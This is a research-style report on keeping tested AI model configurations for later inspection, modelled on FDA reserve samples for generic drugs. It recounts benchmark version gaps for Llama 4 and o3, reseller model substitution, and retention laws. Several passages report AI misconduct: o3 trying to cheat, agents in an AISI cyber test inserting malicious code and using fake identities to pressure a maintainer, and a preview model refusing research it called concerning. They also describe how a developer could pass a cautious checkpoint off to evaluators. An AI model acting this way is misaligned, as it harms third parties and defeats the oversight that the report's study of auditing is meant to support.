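# Keeping tested AI models for later inspection, on the model of pharmaceutical reserve samples

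## What is a pharmaceutical reserve sample, and what would match it in AI?

A pharmaceutical reserve sample is a portion of a tested drug that the tester stores so that a regulator can examine it later. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reserve samples from studies that compare a generic drug with the brand-name original. Whoever runs the study must keep some of the supplies for at least five years after the drug's approval and release them to the agency on request. The FDA introduced the requirement in 1990, after some companies had a brand-name drug tested in place of their own product.

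Artificial intelligence has a similar problem with evidence. Developers run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully or resists misuse, and they often publish the results when they release the model. Regulators, customers and outside researchers then rely on those results. But developers can alter a model's software before release or at any time afterwards, and an outsider who doubts a result has no obvious way to examine the version that was tested. One possible remedy is a rule like the one for drugs, under which developers would keep the exact model they tested, along with the software and settings they used. How well the idea transfers to AI depends on the details of the drug rule, particularly what FDA does with the samples it collects.

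### Bioequivalence studies

The maker of a generic drug does not have to repeat the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. It generally has to show bioequivalence, which means that its product reaches the body at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) quotes the statutory test: there must be no significant difference in the rate or extent of absorption when people take the same molar dose under similar conditions. (An ANDA is an abbreviated new drug application, the form of application that generic manufacturers use.)

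The sponsor is the company that seeks approval and commissions the study. It usually hires a contract research organization, an outside laboratory or clinic, to run the study. The test article is the sponsor's product, and the reference standard is the approved product it is compared with.

In the most common design, healthy adults take a single dose of each product on separate occasions, in random order. Staff draw blood at intervals and measure the concentration of the drug. The highest concentration, or Cmax, indicates how fast the drug is absorbed, and the area under the curve of concentration against time, or AUC, indicates how much is absorbed. For an ordinary tablet, the area runs from the dose to the last measurable concentration. For delayed-release and extended-release products, FDA also wants the area out to infinity, which the analyst estimates by dividing the last measurable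 concentration by the rate constant for elimination and adding the result to the first area. FDA's minimum is 12 subjects with usable data, and it recommends at least 24 for drugs whose absorption varies widely within the same person.

The analyst then compares the averages for the two products. Under the usual criterion, the generic passes if, for both Cmax and AUC, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the test article's average to the reference standard's lies between 80 and 125 percent.

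If a sponsor ships the brand-name drug under its own product's label, the study compares the brand-name drug with itself. The true ratio is then exactly 1, well inside the permitted band, and only chance variation between dosing days can move the estimate away from it. The study will almost certainly pass unless it has too few subjects to give a narrow interval. The result provides no information about the generic, so a tablet that dissolves too slowly or releases its whole dose at once would be approved on the same data as a good one.

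### The substitution cases of 1989

According to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* (1989), Vitarine Pharmaceuticals of Springfield, New Jersey, admitted using samples of Dyazide, a leading blood-pressure drug, in place of its own generic version in the approval process, and voluntarily withdrew the generic.

That autumn the newspaper reported allegations about Bolar Pharmaceutical, a larger generic manufacturer in Copiague, New York. One concerned thioridazine, a psychiatric drug that Sandoz sold as Mellaril. In 1982 Pharmakinetics Laboratories of Baltimore, which Bolar had hired to compare its generic with Mellaril, wrote to Bolar that it believed the test tablets it had received were Mellaril. In a statement that did not name its client, Pharmakinetics said its staff had looked at four batches of test tablets, doubted what they were, and refused to start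 the study. The manufacturer then supplied tablets that appeared legitimate, the study went ahead, and FDA approved the drug. Federal officials stressed in 1989 that the generic on the market was genuine, safe and effective. Bolar's executives could not be reached for comment.

If the allegation was right, the attempt failed because laboratory staff happened to recognise a tablet. FDA found the 1982 letter only during a wider investigation into fraud and bribery in generic drug approvals.

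The other allegation, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported in October, went further. FDA had found indications that Bolar had substituted Macrodantin, a brand-name antibiotic for urinary tract infections, for its own nitrofurantoin in the tests that won approval, and the agency wanted a recall. An FDA spokesman, Jeff Nesbit, said the agency could not assure anyone that the marketed product was therapeutically equivalent to the brand. Bolar's president, Robert Shulman, answered that there was "no difference" between the tested drug and the one on sale. They disagreed about what had been in the supplies that the laboratory received years before. A chemist could have settled the question with a few stored units from those supplies, but FDA had no rule at the time requiring the laboratory to keep any.

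FDA later described the pattern in *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993), without naming companies. It wrote that in several instances a sponsor had given the contract laboratory disguised brand-name product as the test article.

### From shipment to storage

FDA published an interim rule for reserve samples on November 8, 1990, effective that day, and a final rule on April 28, 1993. In Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 320.38 covers bioavailability studies, which measure how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream and how fast, and section 320.63 applies the same duties to the bioequivalence studies required for generic approvals. Much of the practical detail is in FDA guidance, most recently *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024), which the agency issued partly as final policy and partly as a draft for comment.

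The sponsor ships the testing site enough of the test article and the reference standard for both the study and the reserve. The site must draw the reserve from the same supplies it uses for dosing, since otherwise nobody could be sure that the reserve represented them. Some commenters on the interim rule had assumed that the sponsor would separate out the reserve, but FDA clarified in 1993 that it should not.

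An investigator, study coordinator or research pharmacist at the site makes the random selection. In 1993 FDA described a site that picked units at random for the study and kept the remainder. In the draft part of the 2024 guidance, the site instead picks the reserve from each shipment before it gives anyone a dose. FDA explained that inspectors had found sites relying on leftovers. Some had too little left to keep, and others had stored it badly, outside the original containers or in several open ones. The exception is tablets supplied in a single bulk bottle. The site takes out what the study needs and keeps the rest in the bottle.

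Random selection makes cheating hard because a sponsor that wants a brand-name drug in the study and its own generic in the reserve has to guess which containers the site will keep. In one of FDA's worked examples, a study enrols 300 people at five sites, and each site receives two shipments. Each shipment contains 31 bottles of the test article, of which the site keeps one. If a sponsor planted one bottle of its generic in every shipment, the chance of the site reserving that bottle would be 1 in 31 for a single shipment and about 1 in 800 trillion for all ten. If the sponsor could choose which bottle the site kept, it would succeed every time. If it sent only the brand-name drug, the reserve would also contain the brand-name drug, which FDA's chemists look for.

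Several of FDA's more detailed rules follow from the same reasoning. A sponsor may not send individually packed doses for the study and loose bulk tablets for the entire reserve, because the site then couldn't choose which doses to keep. In recent inspections, FDA found companies using the software that assigns patients to treatments to tell sites which numbered container to set aside. FDA objects to this too, because whoever packed the containers knows what each one holds. In blinded studies, where staff should not know which product is which, supplies often come in blocks, such as one coded tube each of test cream, reference cream and placebo. The site keeps whole blocks, and the sponsor supplies a sealed code that FDA can open if necessary.

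After selecting the reserve, the site must label it so that it can be matched to the particular study. FDA declined to prescribe a format but suggested the product name, lot number and study number. The reserve stays in the container the sponsor sent it in, because the container is evidence of what arrived. The site stores it under the conditions on the product's label, in an area that is separate from the testing area and open only to authorised staff. The 2024 draft adds a log of who entered the storage area, when and why, and transfer records that let FDA trace the sample back to the manufacturer. The testing site or an independent storage company holds the reserve so that the sponsor can't swap it later.

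FDA investigators ordinarily collect all or part of the samples when they inspect a site before approval. If they cannot, the agency may require delivery. The person who releases the samples provides a written assurance that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the samples came from the supplies used in the study. The interim rule had called for an unqualified assurance. FDA softened the wording after commenters pointed out that staff turn over, that the signatory might know the sample's history only from company records, and that a false statement to the government could be a crime.

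### Identity checks and repeat studies

FDA can use a reserve sample to establish what the product was or to run the study again. It relies mainly on checking the product's identity.

FDA laboratories examine the reserve samples of the two products chemically and physically to establish their identity and composition. The purpose is to detect whether a reference standard was substituted for the test article. The rule describes the required quantity in terms of "release tests", which a manufacturer performs on a batch before selling it, but FDA stated in 1993 that it did not intend to repeat those tests on the reserve.

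The method works because a generic drug must have the same active ingredient and effect on the body as the original, but may differ from it in almost everything else. Finding the active ingredient therefore proves little about who made a sample. But the two manufacturers usually choose different excipients (the inactive binders, fillers and lubricants in a tablet) or use them in different proportions. Some products also contain tracer ingredients that identify the maker. If a sample labelled as the generic contains the brand's fillers, FDA can tell that it is really the brand-name drug. The agency also photographs tablets and capsules to record their shape, colour and markings, which would have helped in the thioridazine case.

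An identity check can also be done on an aged sample. Many comments on the interim rule objected that drugs would deteriorate over five or more years of storage, so repeating the release tests or the human study could be meaningless. FDA accepted that a product past its shelf life might no longer have its original strength or purity, but replied that a chemist could still tell one formulation from another, and it kept the five-year period. The objection was a good one against repeating the study, but FDA mostly intended the samples for identity checks.

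FDA also keeps whatever is left of the sample in case it needs to do more work, which might include checking that each tablet contains the same amount of drug, measuring how quickly the tablets dissolve, or repeating the bioequivalence study. Repeating the study answers the larger question of whether the result holds up, but it requires new volunteers, new blood samples and a product that has not spoiled.

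Neither use protects against every kind of bad study. *Overview of Reserve Samples*, by FDA chemist Yeh (2022), describes a study in which the records of how volunteers' blood was collected and processed were missing or inconsistent at certain time points. FDA's reviewers could not reconstruct what had happened to the blood and judged some of the concentration data unreliable. Even a perfectly kept reserve of tablets would not have helped, because the doubt was about the measurements, not the drug.

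### How much to keep, and what happens when it is missing

Section 320.38 requires enough of each product for FDA to perform all of the release tests five times. FDA does not perform those tests, and uses the figure only to give every sponsor and laboratory the same rule of thumb for products as different as tablets and creams. Commenters proposed keeping enough for two or three rounds of tests instead. One wanted to keep 10 to 20 units of an inhaler, but FDA insisted on at least 50. The agency said that the full amount would be enough for all its work, including a repeat study if needed. That amount did not include a share for the sponsor to test independently.

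In 2024 FDA relaxed this requirement because its laboratories had acquired more sensitive, less destructive methods and could identify a product from a much smaller sample. It announced that it would generally not enforce the five-times quantity for studies in people if the sites together kept at least 30 single-dose units, such as tablets, or 3 multi-dose units, such as tubes of cream, of each product. The reserve must also include at least one unit in its original container from every shipment used in the study. For laboratory (in vitro) bioequivalence studies, the same numbers apply to each batch, with the same per-shipment condition.

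The requirement to keep samples from every shipment can matter more than the minimum quantity. It exists because a sponsor could send its real product in the first delivery and something else in the third. A cream study with ten sites and five shipments to each has to keep at least 50 tubes of each product, although the minimum is three. A tablet study with five sites, two shipments to each and ten tablets to a bottle has to keep at least 100 tablets, because a site may not open a bottle to make up the number. FDA suggests that sponsors plan fewer and larger shipments.

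The new quantities are much better suited to checking the drug's identity than to repeating the study. In the 300-person example above, the sites keep ten of the 310 bottles of the test article, one from each shipment. Ten bottles are ample for chemical testing but would supply only about ten of the 300 participants. Thirty tablets might be enough for a small single-dose study, given the minimum of 12 subjects, but the policy does not ensure that a reserve is large enough to repeat the study it came from. FDA justified the reduction entirely by the amount it needs to establish identity and composition, and did not repeat its 1993 statement that the reserve would be sufficient for another study.

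The regulation still contains the five-times rule. The lower figures come from a statement about enforcement, which FDA issued as final and applied at once, even to samples already in storage. The rest of the 2024 document, including the recommendation to choose the reserve before dosing, was a draft. It was still a draft in August 2026, when FDA's web page for the document, *Handling and Retention of Bioavailability BA and Bioequivalence BE Testing Samples* (2024), was marked "Not for implementation". FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the documents its drug centre planned to publish that year, includes a further revised draft. The agenda is a weak guide to what FDA will publish, since it also listed the bioequivalence guidance as a revised draft, and FDA issued that one in final form in May.

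FDA may refuse to approve a drug, or withdraw an existing approval, if the applicant or its contract research organization refuses to hand over reserve samples or admit inspectors. One commenter asked FDA to warn the applicant first when a contractor refuses, and give it a chance to intervene. FDA answered that its ordinary procedures already let an applicant respond before a final decision, and advised applicants to write these obligations into their contracts.

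If a site fails to keep the samples, FDA may exclude its data from the assessment, and the sponsor may have to repeat the study if too few subjects remain. Despite this incentive, compliance has been uneven. FDA's *Retention Samples*, an undated page for the industry, lists missing samples among the most common findings of the agency's inspections, and in 2024 FDA still called the problem frequent. Many sites had sent the reserve back to the sponsor, which defeats the purpose. Some doctors who ran studies from their own clinics did not realise that the rule applied to them.

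Yeh describes a clinical site that received three shipments and, on the sponsor's instructions, kept reserves from only two. FDA therefore had no reserves to verify what volunteers dosed from the third shipment had taken. But the site had sent the used and unused supplies from that shipment to an outside storage company, and FDA was able to verify those instead. The site had kept these supplies for other reasons, so the study's partial rescue was more luck than compliance, but it suggests that FDA will accept other physical evidence when it is available.

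### Batch samples, which answer a different question

Drug manufacturers also keep samples under section 211.170 of the same title, part of FDA's manufacturing standards. They must keep some of every batch of finished product, generally at least twice the quantity needed for the required tests, until one year after the expiration date. If a pharmacist reports discoloured tablets or a patient complains that a medicine has stopped working, the manufacturer can examine the sample from that batch.

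These samples would have done little to expose the frauds of the 1980s. The manufacturer takes them from its own production line and stores them itself, so they are evidence of what the factory made. A company that sent a disguised brand-name drug to the laboratory could still have kept genuine samples of its own generic. There was no sample of what the laboratory had received. FDA therefore tells companies to keep the two collections separate, except when a company runs a bioequivalence study in-house on a batch from which it already holds samples. One set may then satisfy both rules if it meets the larger required quantity and the longer retention period.

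The same distinction applies to AI with little change. A developer's archive of released models corresponds to the batch samples. It can show what customers received and may be useful when something goes wrong. An inspector who wants to establish what the safety evaluators tested needs a copy of the model they evaluated.

### The counterpart in AI

Suppose a developer hires an outside group to test whether its new model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. The group is mainly testing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The weights change throughout training, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. A name such as "version 5" may cover several checkpoints, so the name alone does not establish which one the group tested.

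A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. The developer normally gives the model a system prompt, standing instructions that it receives before anything the user types, and changing a few sentences of the prompt can make the model more or less willing to help. For a task with many steps, the evaluators also need a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. A model that can run commands and try again after an error may succeed where the same weights, limited to a single answer, would fail. The system may also include safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Behaviour also depends on the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model, including the numerical precision of the calculations and the sampling settings that govern how the model chooses each next word.

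The tested configuration is the checkpoint, system prompt, scaffold, safeguards and serving stack used together in an evaluation. A reserve copy, the AI counterpart of a reserve sample, is a stored tested configuration plus whatever is needed to run it again. The custodian is whoever stores a reserve sample or reserve copy and controls access to it.

The developer corresponds closely to the drug sponsor, and an outside evaluator to the contract research organization. Other parts of the drug scheme have no clear equivalent. A safety evaluation usually measures a model against a set of tasks or a threshold of danger rather than against an approved product, so there is no reference standard and no brand-name model that would be sure to pass. The equivalent of a substitution would be testing a configuration that is more cautious, less capable or better guarded than the one the public gets. This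 could also happen without any intent to deceive, if the developer kept training the model after the evaluators had finished.

Chemists use up tablets as they test them, and tablets decay, so FDA needs rules about quantity and storage conditions. A model file can be copied without loss, and one good copy would serve for any number of tests. Files are also far easier to compare than fillers and binders, because an inspector can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. However, the drug rule depends on the sponsor delivering bottles to the testing site, which can then pick one to keep. Outside evaluators commonly reach a model through the developer's servers and never hold the weights, so they have nothing to set aside.

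A stored AI model could serve both uses of a reserve sample. An inspector could check whether the stored configuration is the one that the evaluators tested and the one that the developer released. The inspector could also run the evaluation again, perhaps with better methods than existed at the time. FDA relies on the identity check partly because repeating a study means recruiting people and giving them a drug. Many AI evaluations need computers but no volunteers, so repeat tests could play a larger part than they do for drugs, if a stored model can be made to behave as it did. The question for AI is whether developers should have to keep a reserve copy of each configuration that produced the safety results they rely on, in a form that would let someone else establish what was tested and, where it matters, test it again.

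## Have AI models been tested in one version and released in another?

Yes, and the two best-known cases involve Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3. In each case, the version that earned a widely publicised score differed from the one the public could use. Those scores measured capability or popularity, not safety. Safety evaluators have also tested unfinished models and models without their usual safeguards, and in the examples below they or the developer disclosed this. In none of these cases has a developer been proven to have fraudulently substituted a model in a safety evaluation.

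### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, the company credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a website that ranks models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The experimental version ranked second.

Testers soon reported that the released version of Maverick performed noticeably worse on other platforms than its LMArena rank suggested, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta acknowledged using an experimental version for the leaderboard. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement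 that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its leaderboard policies.

LMArena then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd as of April 12. The gap in quality was probably smaller than the gap in rank, because the scores of neighbouring models often differ only marginally, according to The Decoder. Some of the experimental version's success came from presentation. It dropped from second place to fifth under an LMArena setting that tries to discount length and formatting.

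Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said users were seeing uneven quality because some services had not finished adjusting their Llama 4 software. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Neither answer addressed the complaint that Meta had entered a different model on the leaderboard from the one it released.

Meta had also tested many candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, counts 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and 43 when the separate vision leaderboard is included. Google had 10 on the main one. LMArena let developers test private variants without having to publish them. A developer that tests dozens of variants and advertises the best result will get a flattering score partly by luck, even if it releases the same model that won.

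Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later made a more serious allegation. He told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had recently said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was speaking as a senior insider but probably not as a participant.

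### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. Before the announcement, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview solved 75.7 percent of 100 semi-private puzzles when it sampled 6 answers to each. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, which took about 172 times as much computing power, it solved 87.5 percent.

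The released o3 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At medium, the model answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles. The testers marked the other seven wrong, but full marks on them would have raised the score only to 60 percent. At the high setting, the model failed to answer so often that ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

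OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, one that accepted images as well as text and was tuned for chat and other products. Customers could not buy as much computing power per question as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 percent of ARC's public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model directly on them. Any of these differences could have affected the score. ARC Prize could not say how much each one mattered, and in December it had not been able to test a version of the preview without the puzzle training.

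A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems administered by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI had claimed in December that o3 solved more than 25 percent of the problems. In April, Epoch measured about 10 percent for the released model. Crouse (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness.

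Changes to the model may not account for the whole gap. Elliot Glazer, who works on FrontierMath, noted in an online comment that OpenAI's announcement of o3 gave two scores, one of 10 percent or less and another of 25 percent or more. Epoch did not know what produced the higher one. Glazer's guesses included extreme amounts of computing power, access to tools, scaffolding, and a majority vote among many answers. If both December scores came from the same preview model, the settings alone could more than double the score.

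These discrepancies are useful evidence about safety evaluations mainly because tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, also depend on which checkpoint the evaluators have and how much computing power they give it. A developer competing on a leaderboard looks better if the tested model is stronger than the released one, but in a test for dangerous abilities it looks better if the tested model is weaker. If o3's preview had outscored its release by the same amount on a hacking test, the published result would have overstated the released model's danger, which is safer than understating it.

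### Safety tests on unfinished models

Evaluators who want to finish before a model launches usually have to start while the developer is still working on it, so the version they test may never be released.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which it calls Opus 4.5 Preview. AISI gave this snapshot and three other models each a simulated job as a research assistant inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage by any of the four, although the preview often refused to help with research that it described as inappropriate or concerning.

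The institute had designed some scenarios partly around the behaviour of an Opus 4.5 checkpoint earlier than the preview. In one comparison, which asked the model to judge whether the original or the improved test software produced more realistic conversations, the team used the released Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the preview. The team expected this to make little difference, since the two versions had given very similar results on other measures of whether a model can recognise a test. These results are some of the little direct evidence on how closely a snapshot matches a release, but they cover only the recognition of tests and don't establish that the two versions would refuse or sabotage equally often.

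OpenAI wrote in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report for the April 2025 release, that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it did not always specify which version produced which result. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested "earlier checkpoints" over 15 days. It estimated that o3 could complete, with 50 percent reliability, tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and found that the model tried to cheat in roughly 1 percent of attempts. OpenAI's summary of that work does not mention a repeat of these tests on the launch candidate. Its summaries of Apollo Research's tests for deception and Pattern Labs' tests of hacking give only the names of the models, not the versions tested.

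OpenAI also asked outside testers to find image prompts that produced unsafe answers. It gave them several checkpoints of each model over the testing period, including near-final ones, and combined the results. The safety score for o3 is therefore an average over several checkpoints, and no single one could be expected to reproduce it. OpenAI warned that its comparison figures for older live models, such as o1, came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch.

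### Tests without the usual safeguards

Evaluators may also remove safeguards on purpose. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking would end a hacking test early, so evaluators would learn little about what the model could do if someone got past the filter. Turning the filter off lets them measure the underlying ability, but they then need a separate test of how well the safeguards work.

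AISI used such configurations in July 2026 for a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that the models involved were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, neither of which was on sale in the configuration AISI had used. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with cyber safeguards off.

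AISI acknowledged that its design choices and configurations had partly enabled the behaviour. The 10 runs are therefore good evidence of what these models can do with internet access and few restrictions, but a poor estimate of how often paying customers would see it. Anyone checking either point later would need to know exactly which safeguards were off.

### Changes after release

Even if a developer tests the same model it launches, users may be using something different a few months later. Developers and cloud companies serve models through APIs, which let a customer's software send a prompt and receive an answer. The customer pays for a named model but cannot directly see what is running.

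Sometimes only the system prompt changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

To find out how often such changes happen, the team sent the same one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which was one model served by one provider. They followed 10 providers for more than four months and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the first word or word fragment of their answers. In laboratory trials on smaller models, this method could detect a change as small as a single step of further training. The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Rates varied widely by provider, with 9 suspected changes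 across 14 endpoints at the cloud company Fireworks, 1 across 14 at xAI, and none across 19 at OpenAI.

The count is rough. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues flagged only shifts that were very large compared with an endpoint's normal variation, so they may have missed smaller ones. They also couldn't tell a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the changes was probably a superficial adjustment to how the provider splits text into fragments. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

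Their method also needs probabilities, which only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, supplied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the models' answers and tests it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which describes another monitoring project, found large differences in stability between providers of the same named model and within single providers.

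### Substitution by resellers

Outright substitution is a narrower problem than undisclosed change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines it as a provider advertising one model and serving another, whether on purpose or by accident. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a further-trained variant, or another company's model.

The strongest evidence that this has happened comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell indirect access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models on each of three services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed a check that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On two services, answers from a model sold as GPT-5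 most closely matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the check on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Errors at those rates might explain one or two of the 11 failures out of 24, but not all of them. Some failures don't look like cost-cutting. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini resembled the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team did not claim to have proved that the resellers meant to deceive anyone, and did not extend the finding to the 14 services it had not audited.

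Safety results from these resellers can be badly wrong. The team used known tricks for getting models to answer harmful requests and scored how harmful the answers were. With one trick, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's official service but only about 0.67 or 0.68 through the resellers. A researcher testing through a reseller would have concluded that the model was safer than it was. All three reseller endpoints had passed an identity check as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one was a suspiciously weak match. On a set of medical questions, their accuracy was about 37 percent, against 83.82 percent for the official service. Either the check misidentified the model or the resellers ran the right model in a way that changed its behaviour, and in both cases identifying the model by name would not be enough.

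A provider that substitutes another model only occasionally is harder to catch. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies simulated a provider that secretly answered 10 percent of requests with another model. Their test requires the text of 200 answers and a copy of the model the provider claims to serve. It caught the provider at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. On 26 real endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent.

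The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, obtained from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected the substitute at a 10 percent substitution rate, even with 400 answers, and detected it only 7 percent of the time at 25 percent. When the researchers obtained the same release from another company, the test detected it 69 percent of the time with 200 answers. A developer that wanted to mislead safety evaluators would presumably also choose a closely related model, such as an extra-cautious checkpoint of the same model.

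### What a reserve copy would have settled

The Maverick case is the closest to deception by a developer. Meta partly disclosed the difference by mentioning the experimental version in its announcement, but few readers would have understood that the score belonged to a model they could not download. LMArena exposed the gap in performance without a reserve copy by testing the released version, which took a few days. LeCun's allegation would be much harder to check from outside. If the team did use different models for different benchmarks, a stored copy of each tested configuration would let an inspector work out which model earned which score. The FDA's requirement of a sample from every shipment guards against the same trick.

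Some of the resellers may also have deceived their customers. A reserve copy kept by the original developer could show how the named model behaves on a disputed test. While the official service still offers that model, a researcher can usually learn the same thing by repeating the test there. The copy would become valuable once the developer had changed or withdrawn the model.

With o3, the Opus 4.5 preview and the AISI cyber tests, the developer or the evaluator disclosed that the tested and released versions differed, and no one disputed it. The open question about o3 was why the scores had fallen. An inspector with the o3 preview could have run it on Epoch's April problems and then varied the settings one at a time. The weights alone would not have been enough, because Epoch did not know what computing power, tools or voting procedure had produced the 25 percent score. Even with all the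 settings, repeating a test could be expensive. ARC Prize later estimated from retail prices that the 1,024-sample run cost about $4,560 per puzzle. A stored copy of the Opus 4.5 preview would have let AISI run the last comparison in its study on the intended model.

METR's early checkpoints look like ordinary development, and so do many of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, although the providers' silence makes it impossible to be sure. A reserve copy of METR's checkpoints would show how much o3 changed between the test and the launch. Such a copy would help less in explaining changes to a model already on sale. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so a reference copy already existed. Outsiders lacked a record of what the provider was running before and after the change. In pharmaceutical terms, they needed the manufacturer's batch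 samples more than the reserve samples from the study.

No fraud has been proven in these safety tests, but that is only mildly reassuring. The laboratory that doubted Bolar's tablets could look at them, while an evaluator who reaches a model only through the developer's servers has nothing comparable to examine. If a developer had supplied a slightly more cautious checkpoint for a safety test and deleted it afterwards, the evaluator's stored answers might not reveal the substitution.

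## What do laws and companies already require to be kept?

Laws and companies mostly require developers to keep documents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of powerful AI models to keep some records about risk, but none of these laws expressly requires a developer to keep the model it tested. New York came closest when its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have made developers keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat their safety tests, but in March 2026 it replaced that requirement with a much weaker one. Among companies, Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models, though it does not list inspection among its reasons.

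A developer could keep three things from a test. The first is documents that record what the developer did and found, as a study report does for a drug. The second is the more detailed information needed to repeat the test, including the questions, scoring rules, scaffold and settings. With it, another group could run the same procedure on any model it can access. The third is the tested model itself. Without it, a group that gets a different score can't tell whether the model has changed or the original report was wrong.

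| Rule | Documents about tests | Information sufficient to repeat a test | The tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Safety protocol, for deployment plus five years | Yes, for deployment plus five years | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Unredacted versions of redacted documents, for five years | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of redacted documents, for five years | No | No |
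| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, and audit reports for deployment plus five years | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation, for ten years under the code | Descriptions of evaluation methods and results | No |
| Anthropic's voluntary commitment | A report on each retired model | No | Only if released or in significant internal use |

### New York's replication clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, passed the state legislature in June 2025. It applied to frontier models, defined mainly as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before deploying such a model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail how it would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious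 injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The developer also had to record the specific tests and results behind its assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". It had to keep these records, an unredacted copy of the protocol, and the dates of any revisions for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

Epoch AI could have used a record of that kind to answer its questions about the settings behind o3's higher mathematics score. For a safety test, the New York clause would have required the developer to write down such settings, but only "as and when reasonably possible", which left some room for gaps.

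However, the clause covered the test procedure, not the tested model. A developer could have kept complete instructions for a hacking test and deleted the checkpoint it was run on. An outsider could then have run the test on the released model, but a higher score would not have shown that the published score was false. The bill expressly gave the attorney general access to the safety protocol on request, but had no similar provision for the test records.

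As introduced in the New York State Assembly, the bill also required an annual independent audit, with the auditor's report kept for the same period as the test records. The legislature dropped the audit before passing the bill but left the replication clause in.

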